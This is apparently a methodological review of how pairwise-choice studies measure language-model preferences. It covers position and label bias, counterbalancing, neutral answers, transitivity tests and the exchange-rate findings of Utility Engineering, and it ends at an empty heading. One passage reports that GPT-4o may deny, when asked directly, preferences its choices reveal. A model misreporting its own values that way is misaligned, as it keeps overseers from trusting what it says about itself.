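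The prompts did improve the answers, producing many more correct size judgements than methods that steer a model by altering its activations. A model can apparently answer most questions about size correctly and still produce a map unlike the human one. One possible reason is that kind still influences people when they judge size. A model that judged only by diameter would get every question right, but its map would not reflect that influence.

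These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may switch between attributes more easily. But a map built from the neutral question depends on how a model interprets the word "similar" as well as on what information it has about the objects. If size doesn't appear in such a map, the model may still have information about size, and a researcher would have to ask about size directly to find out. The steering study also presented each triplet in only one order, so the position of the options in the prompt could explain some of the mismatch.

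## How order, labels and forced choice change the answers

A comparison query must order and label its options, and both the order and the labels can change a model's answer. Researchers usually use counterbalancing, which means asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers. This stops a bias towards the first option from favouring any particular item, but an average near one half can then have quite different causes.

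### Four reasons for a rate near one half

Suppose a researcher asks a model 40 times to choose between two job offers, X and Y, listing each offer first in half of the trials, and the model chooses X about half the time. The model may be indifferent, valuing the two offers equally. It may find them incomparable, neither ranking one above the other nor valuing them equally. It may lean weakly towards one, since 40 draws with an observed rate of 0.5 are compatible with true rates from about 0.34 to 0.66. Or it may have a position lock, giving the same letter whichever offer that letter stands for.

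The average does little to separate these cases, as three invented models show.

| Invented model | Chose X, out of 40 | Choice rate for X |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 20 | 0.50 |
| Answers at random | 20 | 0.50 |
| Leans towards X | 24 | 0.60 |

The same answers look different when the researcher counts the letters in each order separately.

| Invented model | Answered "A" when X was A, out of 20 | Answered "A" when X was B, out of 20 |
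|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 20 | 20 |
| Answers at random | 11 | 11 |
| Leans towards X | 12 | 8 |

Write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the shares of "A" answers in the two orders. Two numbers then summarise each pair:

$$\text{rate for X} = \frac{a_1 + (1 - a_2)}{2}, \qquad \text{rate for the letter A} = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{2}$$

The model locked onto one letter chooses X 50% of the time and that letter 100% of the time. The random model's rates are 50% and 55%, and the rates for the model that leans towards X are 60% and 50%. Counterbalanced studies already collect the data for both rates but often publish only the rate for X.

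Neither number distinguishes indifference from incomparability, because in either case a model could choose at random or default to one letter. Philosophers use a small improvement to tell them apart. If someone is exactly indifferent between two jobs, slightly raising the salary of one should make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, the jobs were not equal in value. The same test works on a model, provided that it reliably prefers the higher-paid version of the job when it compares the two versions directly.

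### Dilemmas that models answered by letter

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, looked for position locks in nine models from five companies. They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean that set one value against another, such as candour against care, and asked each model for a single letter. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 in each order. They summarised the choices with an index of how decisive a model is:

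$$E = \text{average over dilemmas of } 2\,|P_i - 0.5|$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of answers to dilemma $i$ that favour one particular side. The index is 1 if a model always takes the same side of each dilemma, and 0 if every $P_i$ is one half. An auditor could easily take a low index to mean that a model has no strong values.

Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the model's more frequent letter was the same in both orders. The three models with a low index also had the most locked dilemmas. They then retested these models through three forms of access: the client originally used for each model, which for Anthropic's models was the company's subscription command-line tool; the raw programming interface (API); and the API with reasoning enabled.

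| Model | Locked share: client, API, reasoning | Index: client, API, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61, 0.39, 0.22 | 0.34, 0.66, 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50, 0.28, 0.17 | 0.48, 0.79, 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.00, none, 0.22 | 0.06, none, 0.63 |

DeepSeek's model returns no answer without a reasoning budget, so it has no middle value. Through its original client, it was locked on all 18 dilemmas and answered "B" in 95% of draws. A reader who saw only the first index would have called the model neutral. With reasoning enabled, its answers mostly followed the content.

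Across the nine models, the locked share and the index had a correlation of −0.986. Won and colleagues caution that this is largely structural. A locked dilemma usually has a rate near one half and adds almost nothing to the index, so the index can't rise far above one minus the locked share. For Opus 4.8, with 11 of 18 dilemmas locked, that limit is about 0.39, and its index was 0.34. On the seven dilemmas without a lock, which are more informative, Opus had an index of 0.62, so it was moderately decisive when it responded to the content.

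Random answers can also produce locked dilemmas. The random model in the invented table answered "A" 11 times out of 20 in both orders, so this rule would count it as locked. With 20 draws per order, a random respondent would be counted as locked on 34% of dilemmas on average, or about 6 of 18. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are clearly above that level, but Sonnet's 9 is not, and Won and colleagues treat its lock as undetermined. Testing each dilemma separately would be more sensitive. For example, Opus answered "B" in all 40 draws on one dilemma, which independent coin flips would do less than once in a trillion attempts.

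Reasoning does not seem to explain all of the improvement in the table. The index for Opus rose when Won and colleagues changed the client, with reasoning off before and after. Enabling reasoning then reduced the locked dilemmas from seven to four and left the index almost unchanged. Even at maximum effort, Opus reasoned before only 17.6% of its answers.

Part of the client's effect may come from its system prompt, the hidden instructions it sends with every question. When Won and colleagues added a typical agent-style system prompt to the API, Opus's choice rates moved by 0.17 on average and Sonnet's by 0.13. Opus refused in 85 of 720 replies without the prompt and in none with it. But the prompt did not bring Opus's answers closer to those from the client, so the specific cause of that difference remains unknown.

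Refusals can create a false lock. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of 40 draws, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The software that extracted choices from the replies counted any "A" or "B" in the text, so the dilemma looked locked. Won and colleagues found the error because they had kept the raw replies.

The evidence comes from 18 dilemmas that the researchers wrote, and four of the nine models are from Anthropic. The researchers also tested a later model, Claude Opus 5. In English, it had at most one locked dilemma at each of five effort settings, while in Korean it had three. Some locks therefore remained, but these differences are too small to establish a trend.

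### Whether a fixed answer can express indifference

Mazeika and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. In an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, they argue that when only "A" and "B" are allowed, a model with no preference can express indifference by always choosing the same letter. Averaging over both orders then gives a rate of 0.5, which would be the right value for an indifferent model.

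Their clearest example is a choice between money and a car. When the sum was $3,000, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. GPT-4o could therefore respond to the content, and it gave the same letter in both orders only at the sum between two where its preference was clear. However, the sums are too far apart to show that it was exactly indifferent at $3,000. If it also gave the same letter in both orders at $2,500 and $4,000, the small-improvement test would suggest that the options were incomparable for it, or that a position effect was strong enough to hide a real preference.

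They also report that averaging over both orders made their fitted utilities more accurate on held-out choices for many models. This supports averaging but is weaker evidence about what a lock means, because removing a simple bias towards one letter would also improve the predictions.

The two explanations are hard to separate because a simple bias also produces locks mainly on close choices. Suppose the first option gets a fixed bonus of $b$ logits, and the model prefers X to Y by $g$ logits. At a low temperature, the model answers "A" in both orders whenever $|g| < b$. At a temperature of 1, with illustrative values of $g = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, it chooses X 92% of the time when X is first and 18% when X is second. The average is 55%, compared with 62% if there were no bonus. Averaging over the two orders keeps the bias from favouring either option, but the result is still closer to 50% than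 it would be without the bias.

Buchanan and Foster avoid this by averaging logits instead of probabilities. If $\Delta u$ is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" in one order, and $\Delta u'$ is the same difference after the options swap places, their corrected gap is

$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta u - \Delta u')$$

In the example, this is $(2.5 - 1.5)/2 = 0.5$, which is exactly the preference. A researcher without access to logits can make the same correction with log-odds estimated from the counts in each order, but only if the model gives both answers at least once in each order. If it answers "A" 20 times out of 20 in both orders, the counts can't give a usable estimate of $g$, and recording 0.5 is a convention.

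Won and colleagues' results limit how far indifference can explain a lock. DeepSeek's index rose from 0.06 to 0.63 when the model was accessed differently, which should not have happened if its lock had reflected a settled indifference on all 18 dilemmas. A lock is better evidence of indifference if it persists across clients and reasoning settings but disappears when one option clearly improves, as in the car example.

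### Position effects are strongest in close choices

Buchanan and Foster's experiments with investments show how the position effect depends on the strength of the preference. They gave 12 non-reasoning models (seven open-weight and five proprietary) choices between investments described by expected return and risk. They used six diagnostics, each scored from 0 to 1, to test whether the choices were consistent enough to treat as preferences. The diagnostics other than completeness and reflexivity generally used answers corrected for position.

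| Diagnostic | What a score of 1 requires | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability is on the permitted labels | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical investments are equally likely to win | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Higher return with lower risk always wins | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Gradual improvement leads through a point of indifference | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 0.857–1.000 |
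| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A clearly worse third option leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

Every model satisfied monotonicity and continuity, and transitivity mostly held. Most models failed reflexivity badly, favouring one label even when the two investments were identical. The reflexivity score is calculated by dividing the difference between the two labels' probabilities by their sum, then subtracting the result from one, so a 90–10 split scores 0.2. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. Models also violated independence to varying degrees. The lowest independence score, 0.122, corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 to a factor of about 1.2.

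Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position explains both failures, because models with low reflexivity also tended to violate independence. The correlation is weak, though, at about 0.24 across the 12 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.00 on reflexivity but 0.80 on independence, while Gemma 2 9B scored 0.80 on reflexivity and 0.33 on independence. Correcting for position may therefore not make choices between two options stable when a third is added.

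Failing reflexivity does no harm when the investments are identical, because either answer leads to the same outcome. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open-weight models chose the same slot in both orders, to see whether position also decided choices with different outcomes.

| Type of choice | Share decided by position | Average size of the corrected logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| One investment is better in both respects | 0% (0 of 1,260) | 6.1 |
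| Higher return against lower risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal value according to the fitted preferences | 42% | 1.8 |

These counts come directly from logits, so sampling noise does not inflate them as it does the count of locked dilemmas. They are consistent with a position bonus that changes the choice only when the model's preference is small. The effect still matters in the middle row, where the order of the prompt changed which risk the model accepted in about one choice in seven.

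When Buchanan and Foster asked four of the small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated bonus grew in size in all four and changed direction in one. The logits also became more sensitive to returns, but not enough to cancel the increase. For Llama 3.1 8B, the bonus was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without an explanation and 14 with one. For Qwen 3 8B, it rose from 1.0 point to 1.9. Won and colleagues tested models trained to reason, on a different kind of question, which may explain why their results differ. Researchers therefore still need to measure both orders when they ask a model to think first.

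### How much an average can conceal

The effect of order can be large even in a counterbalanced study. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films, showing each pair in both orders. The models tended to prefer the model-written text more strongly than people did. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the 27 runs in which the researchers had recorded the position of each choice. In the median run, the model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different text, for 40% of the items, with a range across runs of 8% to 84%.

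These percentages can include locks that arose by chance, because each item usually had only one trial in each order and a model answering at random would choose the same position twice in half of all cases. How often each model chose the first text overall is better evidence of a position effect, and this ranged from 11% to 92%. In 18 of the 27 runs, the model-written text also won significantly more often in one position than in the other.

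If order decides a share $q$ of the items and the rest favour model-written text at a rate $c$, the counterbalanced rate is

$$(1-q)\,c + \frac{q}{2}$$

With $q = 0.4$ and $c = 0.8$ (invented figures), the observed rate is 0.68. In the actual runs, removing the items that order had decided changed the rate by 0.145 on average and by 0.424 at most. The corrected rates describe only the items on which a model was consistent, so they are not better estimates for the whole set. Żatuchin still concludes that the original finding stands, and that position bias does not explain why models showed no detectable preference for their own text over other models' text. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands.

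A balanced total can also hide order effects on individual questions. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, 12 of 15 models chose the first of two persuaders between 45% and 58% of the time. A model that always answered "A" on half of the questions and "B" on the other half, whatever the order, would also choose the first persuader 50% of the time. Only the counts for each question could rule this out.

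### The letter or the place

When "A" always labels the first option, a model that prefers the letter "A" looks the same as one that prefers the first position. To separate the two biases, the researcher has to swap the labels as well as the options, so that "B" sometimes comes first, or use different labels altogether. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) explains that if probability attaches to the label itself, the preference should shift when the label changes.

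The evidence is mixed on whether label bias or position bias matters more. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier work in which label bias was stronger than position bias, and a study in which 43 models favoured "A" even when the options were in random order. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference in their results. Mazeika and colleagues replaced A and B with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2", and GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated. Stable utilities do not rule out a label bias on close pairs, because a bias that affects all items equally can leave the ranking unchanged.

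### When a model may decline to choose

Forced choice turns "these are equal" and "it depends" into a vote for one side, and changing the order of the options can't solve this. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of allowing 24 models to give these two answers. They asked about 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways. Each model compared two values in the abstract to show its stated preferences. It also chose between two actions in each of 3,000 detailed dilemmas, where each action served different values, to show its revealed preferences.

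In the stated-preference questions, the models gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Some, such as Qwen 3 8B, mostly answered "Depends", while Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases. A forced-choice study would have recorded both neutral answers as preferences or as averages near one half. Offering both answers gives some indication of whether a model treats the options as equal or as impossible to rank without more context.

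Allowing neutral answers also changed how well stated and revealed preferences agreed. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the 16 values by stated preference and by revealed preference, then correlated the two rankings. When both methods forced a choice, the correlation varied widely between models. When only the stated-preference questions allowed neutral answers, the correlation rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When both methods allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models.

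Much of this pattern depends on leaving all neutral answers out of the rankings. Leaving out weak stated preferences removes noise, so it makes sense that the remaining ones predict forced choices better. But if a model is neutral in nearly every case, its ranking rests on a few unusual ones. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them leaves only 12 decisive comparisons, fewer than the 15 needed to connect all the values. The correlations are also imprecise, because correlations between unrelated rankings of 16 values have a standard deviation of about 0.26. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore compatible with no agreement, while 0.7 is not.

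A model that often gives neutral answers may still have preferences. Developers may have trained it to avoid taking sides, which makes "Depends" the easiest reply. The position of that option in the list can also affect how often the model chooses it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that the order of the options affected whether a model answered or abstained on questions about social bias.

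Mahajan and colleagues recommend modelling neutral answers instead of discarding them. One established way is Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives a tie between items with strengths $v_i$ and $v_j$ the probability

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{v_i v_j}}{v_i + v_j + \nu\sqrt{v_i v_j}}$$

where $\nu$ measures the respondent's general tendency to declare ties. With $\nu = 2$, equally strong items tie 50% of the time, and items whose strengths are 9 to 1 tie 37.5% of the time. A tie then counts as evidence that two items are close. "Depends" makes no such claim, so a researcher should report it separately and not enter it as a tie.

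### What to report

A reader needs five kinds of information to judge whether an average near one half says anything about a model's preferences:

1. **Both orders, shown separately.** For every pair, give the choice rate in each order and the rate for each position. Won and colleagues recommend publishing the share of locked items beside any index of decisiveness, and comparing it with the share expected from random answers.
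2. **Random labels.** Draw the labels from a set with no obvious order, such as "K" and "R", and vary them independently of position. State how the software converts replies into choices, keep the raw text, and count refusals instead of extracting a letter from them.
3. **Several wordings.** When Buchanan and Foster presented the same investments in a compact table, Ministral 3 8B's reflexivity rose from 0.09 to 0.72. A more neutral wording lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 0.80 to 0.17. A position effect measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to another. Translation is a larger change of the same kind. In Won and colleagues' study, switching from Korean to English reversed the majority choice on two to six of the 18 dilemmas, depending on the model.
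4. **An allowed tie.** Ask the questions once with forced choice and once with separate answers for "equal" and "depends", and vary where those answers appear in the list. Report how often the model used each one, and how the analysis treated them.
5. **The access settings.** Give the exact model version, the date, the client, any known system prompt, the temperature, the token limit and the reasoning setting. For a model that can decide whether to reason, also report how often it did so.

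Varying the order, labels and wording need not take more calls than repeating a single prompt. The 40 calls that Won and colleagues made for each dilemma would be enough for two draws of every combination of two orders, two label assignments and five wordings. The version that allows ties would need additional calls, but a researcher could make them only for pairs whose average is close to one half.

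## Whether one ranking lies behind the answers

Fitted scores can't reveal circular preferences, and they would also hide a model's switches between two opposed sets of priorities. To test whether one ranking could have produced the choices, a researcher has to check that the choice rates for different pairs are consistent with each other.

### Cycles and two kinds of transitivity

A cycle is a set of choices that no ranking can satisfy, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If each pair is asked only once, a cycle is weak evidence that the model has no ranking, because noise alone can produce one. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three pairs are cycles, so a model that answers at random produces a cycle 25% of the time. A model with a clear ranking, which picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 90%, still produces one 11% of the time.

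Choice rates are more informative, and two standards for them are common. Suppose a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires its rate of choosing A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. The table gives three invented cases.

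| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 90% | holds | holds |
| 70% | 80% | 60% | holds | fails |
| 70% | 80% | 40% | fails | fails |

If A beats C only 40% of the time, the majority choices form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three. If A beats C 60% of the time, the ranking A, B, C matches every majority choice, but the rates are impossible if every item's noise is independent and has the same distribution. Under that assumption, a win rate depends only on the gap between two items' scores and rises with it. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so A should beat C at least 80% of the time.

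### Coherent choices in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models have coherent value systems, and much of their evidence concerns transitivity. They asked 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They drew groups of three outcomes at random and calculated the probability of a cycle. The probability fell steeply as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and was below 1% for the largest models.

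The Thurstone fits showed a similar trend, with the fitted utilities predicting more of the held-out choices of more capable models. Larger models also had stronger preferences on average. Linear probes, which use a simple formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, were more accurate for larger models too. Mazeika and colleagues infer from these results that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense" and are more than repeated biases from the training data.

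The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the largest models order most of these outcomes consistently. It is weaker evidence about outcomes that a model values almost equally, because a random group of three from such a varied list usually contains large differences. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million groups of three, so a 1% rate would still mean about 207,000 cycles, probably concentrated among these nearly equal outcomes.

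The accuracy of the fits is also a lenient test. Mazeika and colleagues reduced each choice rate to the majority choice before scoring the predictions. A model whose rates were 70%, 80% and 60%, as in the table, could get a perfect score while violating strong transitivity. This evidence supports a common order of outcomes but is only weak evidence about whether one set of priorities produced the rates.

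Their robustness checks have a similar limit. When they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, or put long software-engineering logs before them, GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated. This suggests that the averages are stable, but it doesn't show that the model follows a single ranking. A model that followed one ranking 60% of the time and another 40% of the time would have equally stable averages, as long as the proportions did not change.

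### Exchange rates between lives

The paper's most widely noticed results are its exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be the lives of people from one country, and fitted a curve to the utilities of each X:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Two quantities are worth the same to the model if their utilities are equal. When the curves for X and Y have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is

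$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$$

By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

Because the formula divides by the slope, a model with only a moderate preference between countries can have a large exchange rate if its slope is small, meaning that the number of people saved has little effect on its choices. In an invented example, a model chooses one Japanese life over one American life 75% of the time, which is a utility gap of about 0.67 if the two variances sum to 1. The exchange rate is then about 2 if the slope is 1, but about 9.5 if the slope is 0.3.

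Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenged the result on different grounds. They gave GPT-4o all the pairs of the 11 countries in the original analysis, in both orders and at the same temperature. With a four-point scale that forced it to favour one country, GPT-4o again treated the countries unequally. With a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair. They concluded that the format of the question largely shapes the answers, which do not reveal stable internal preferences.

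The experiment shows that the inequality depends on forcing a choice. GPT-4o may still have a leaning, since training to avoid taking sides could also produce neutral answers. A model with no leaning would have given the countries roughly equal scores on the four-point scale. The two results are consistent with a modest leaning that GPT-4o does not express when it can decline to choose. The experiment can't test the factor of ten because, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, they averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates. A better test would offer the neutral answer with unequal numbers, such as ten American lives against one Japanese life, because a model that values lives equally should then choose the ten.

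In separate tests on five models, Khan and colleagues found that changes as small as reversing the order of the answer options often moved survey answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' human populations. This finding and the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* can both be right, because utilities for 500 very different outcomes can correlate strongly across formats even when small differences, such as those between two countries, change with the format.

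### Testing for a single ranking

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested strong transitivity directly in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In four tasks of 50 items each, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The people came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each task several times, with four wordings, both orders of each pair, and random letters as labels.

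For each group of three items, they measured how far the choice rates fell short of strong transitivity, and averaged the shortfalls:

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k) \in T} \max\left(\max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\ 0\right)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the rate at which the model chose $i$ over $j$, and $T$ contains every group of three items, with the items in each group ordered by average win rate. A group with rates of 70%, 80% and 60% contributes a shortfall of 0.2.

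Sampling noise alone makes $D$ positive, so Chawla and colleagues needed to know how large $D$ would be if one ranking lay behind the answers. They fitted a curve for the probability that one item beats another, requiring only that it rise with the difference between the items' average win rates. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared each set's $D$ with the observed one.

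The observed violations were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. To rule out effects of wording and order, the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of the two, and the excess remained significant in all of them. The median excess was between 0.011 and 0.092 in 26 of the 27 reported combinations of model and task. The exception was Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, where the excess of 0.0002, a fiftieth of a percentage point, was statistically significant but far too small to matter.

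The simulations use an item's average win rate to approximate its latent score, which can introduce error. In an invented Bradley–Terry example, 48 items have scores near 0 and two have scores of 5 and 7. The average win rates of the top two differ by only 0.02, yet one beats the other 88% of the time. Two items with scores near 0 and the same difference in average win rate would split about 52 to 48. A single curve relating win-rate differences to win probabilities can't fit both pairs, so the simulations may misjudge how much violation to expect by chance.

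### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and follows different ones at different times. Voting theorists have long known that combining consistent rankings can produce cycles. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, even though every answer follows a consistent ranking.

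Their model is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Before each answer, the respondent draws ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then flips a fair coin with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise chooses according to that ranking's latent scores $\theta_{ik}$:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The fit allows up to five rankings, with a prior that favours using few of them. To summarise how many a respondent uses, the paper reports an effective number, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally.

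The method found three rankings in the human answers to the Moral Machine, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15% (an effective number of 2.6). The ranking with the most weight places children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The next places law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, above children and pregnant women. Averaging the two would hide a real disagreement. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the answers came from many different people.

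Google's Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking on this task, which resembled the human ranking with the most weight (rank correlation 0.68). The older Gemma 3 12B had about two rankings, and neither resembled the main human ones. The two models' overall rankings had a correlation of only 0.06.

Questions about city populations have right answers, so different values can't explain inconsistent responses to them. Denver is the 19th-largest US city. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, it came third, almost level with New York, in rankings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the ranking with the most weight. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, because the errors are concentrated in particular cities.

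To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, they hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden choice rates at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine and small or absent for cities and jokes. The paper attributes the small gains to these tasks being close to having a single ranking. But it estimates 4.86 rankings for cities and 3.49 for jokes in OLMo 3 7B, so in such cases the extra rankings seem to have barely improved the predictions.

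The number of rankings is also a poor guide to how inconsistent a model is, as a few of the published estimates show.

| Model and task | Excess violation of strong transitivity | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 0.041 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Moral Machine | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, jokes | 0.012 | 2.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B, cities | 0.063 | 4.86 |
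| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Moral Machine | 0.078 | 4.89 |

In eight of the 28 fits to language models, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking, even though the transitivity test had found evidence against a single ranking with identical noise for the same models and tasks. Something other than a mixture of rankings must explain the violations in those eight cases, and it could also contribute to the violations in the others.

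The highest estimates, 4.86 and 4.89, are the least secure because they lie just below the cap of five, where the method is weakest and the cap itself may have limited the result. Chawla and colleagues simulated answers from mixtures of one, two, three and five rankings to test whether the fit could recover them. Recovery was nearly perfect with one ranking but worse with five, mainly for the rankings with little weight. It was also worse when there were many similar rankings or when coin flips dominated. Four of the 28 fits also converged poorly.

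The paper acknowledges correlated noise as a rival explanation. Many of the people in the Moral Machine task differ in only one respect, such as whether they are crossing legally. In an invented example, a model chooses which of two people to sacrifice, and the pairs are drawn from an athlete crossing against the signal, the same athlete crossing legally, and an executive. It sacrifices the lawbreaking athlete rather than the law-abiding one 95% of the time, because nothing else distinguishes them. It sacrifices the law-abiding athlete rather than the executive 50% of the time, and the lawbreaking athlete rather than the executive 55% of the time. Strong transitivity requires that last rate to be at least 95%, yet one ranking with correlated noise can produce all three rates. Whatever makes the model's view of athletes fluctuate affects both athletes equally, so it cancels out when they are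 compared with each other but not when either is compared with the executive.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Chawla and colleagues present their test as evidence against every model with a single ranking and random noise, including the Thurstone fits by Mazeika and colleagues in *Utility Engineering*. But the test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item, whereas those fits estimate a separate variance for each outcome. Unequal variances can violate strong transitivity even when there is a single ranking. The example in the section on scales does so by about seven percentage points, and the violation can be much larger.

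Suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0.9 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{9.01}}\right) = 0.51, \quad P(B \text{ over } C) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.02}}\right) \approx 1, \quad P(A \text{ over } C) = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{9.01}}\right) = 0.63$$

B beats C almost always, so strong transitivity requires A to beat C almost always too. A beats C only 63% of the time, a shortfall of 0.37, even though A has the highest mean and the model has only one ranking of means. Violations of strong transitivity are therefore evidence against the assumption of identical noise, but they do not by themselves refute the fits of Mazeika and colleagues.

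The Denver result looks much like this example. If DeepSeek-R1 14B's estimate of Denver's size is much less certain than its estimates for most other cities, a Thurstone model would give Denver a large variance. A mixture, which has no variances for individual items, could imitate this only by placing Denver high in some rankings and low in others. The simulated data used to validate the mixture all came from the mixture model, so they don't show how many rankings it would find in answers generated from one ranking with unequal variances.

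Majority cycles would be much stronger evidence. With normal noise, an item wins more than half the time only if its mean is higher, and means can't form a cycle. This holds for unequal variances and even for correlated noise. Clear majority cycles that persisted with more samples would therefore refute both the Thurstone model of Mazeika and colleagues and the model with identical noise that Chawla and colleagues tested. (Independent noise with a different lopsided shape for each item could still produce them, as with sets of dice in which each die usually beats the next.)

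Chawla and colleagues describe one majority cycle. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a clear margin, the old woman rather than the athlete. But this is one of 19,600 groups of three in that task. Their results table reports violations of strong transitivity and of a stricter condition specific to the Bradley–Terry model, but not of weak transitivity.

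The studies also differ in almost everything else that could affect the result.

| | Mazeika and colleagues | Chawla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 varied outcomes | 50 similar items in each of four tasks |
| Models | 23, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 open-weight models, up to 35 billion parameters |
| Pairs | An adaptive selection | All 1,225 in each task |
| Noise in the single-ranking model | Normal, with a separate variance for each item | Any shape, but the same for every item |
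| Measure of consistency | Share of cycles in random groups of three | Average shortfall from strong transitivity |
| Held-out test | Majority choices | Choice rates |

Similar items produce more close comparisons, and smaller models had more cycles in *Utility Engineering* too, so Chawla and colleagues would probably have found more inconsistency whichever measure they used. Qwen 2.5 14B, the only model on both papers' lists, would be a good candidate for a direct comparison. A researcher could give it one set of items and calculate all the statistics on the same answers.

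The comparison of how well models predict held-out choice rates should include a Thurstone model with a separate variance for each item. For 50 items, it has 98 free parameters, compared with 49 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 254 for a mixture of five rankings. If it predicted as well as the mixture, there would be little reason to suppose that the AI model switches between rankings.

A Thurstone model and a mixture of rankings can both produce a new order each time. In a Thurstone model, each item's score shifts at random and independently of the others, whereas in a mixture the scores shift together. For example, an AI model that switched from protecting the vulnerable to protecting the law-abiding would change its scores for children, pregnant women, doctors and criminals at the same time. Only coordinated shifts like this would suggest competing principles.

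Both studies collected each answer in a separate conversation, which makes coordinated shifts hard to detect. No two answers are known to come from the same ranking, and the rankings in the mixture are fitted only to the choice rates. A researcher could instead ask for several comparisons in one conversation and check whether the answers agree with one ranking more often than chance would predict. The test would need to control for any influence of earlier answers on later ones.

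### When the baseline decides the leaderboard

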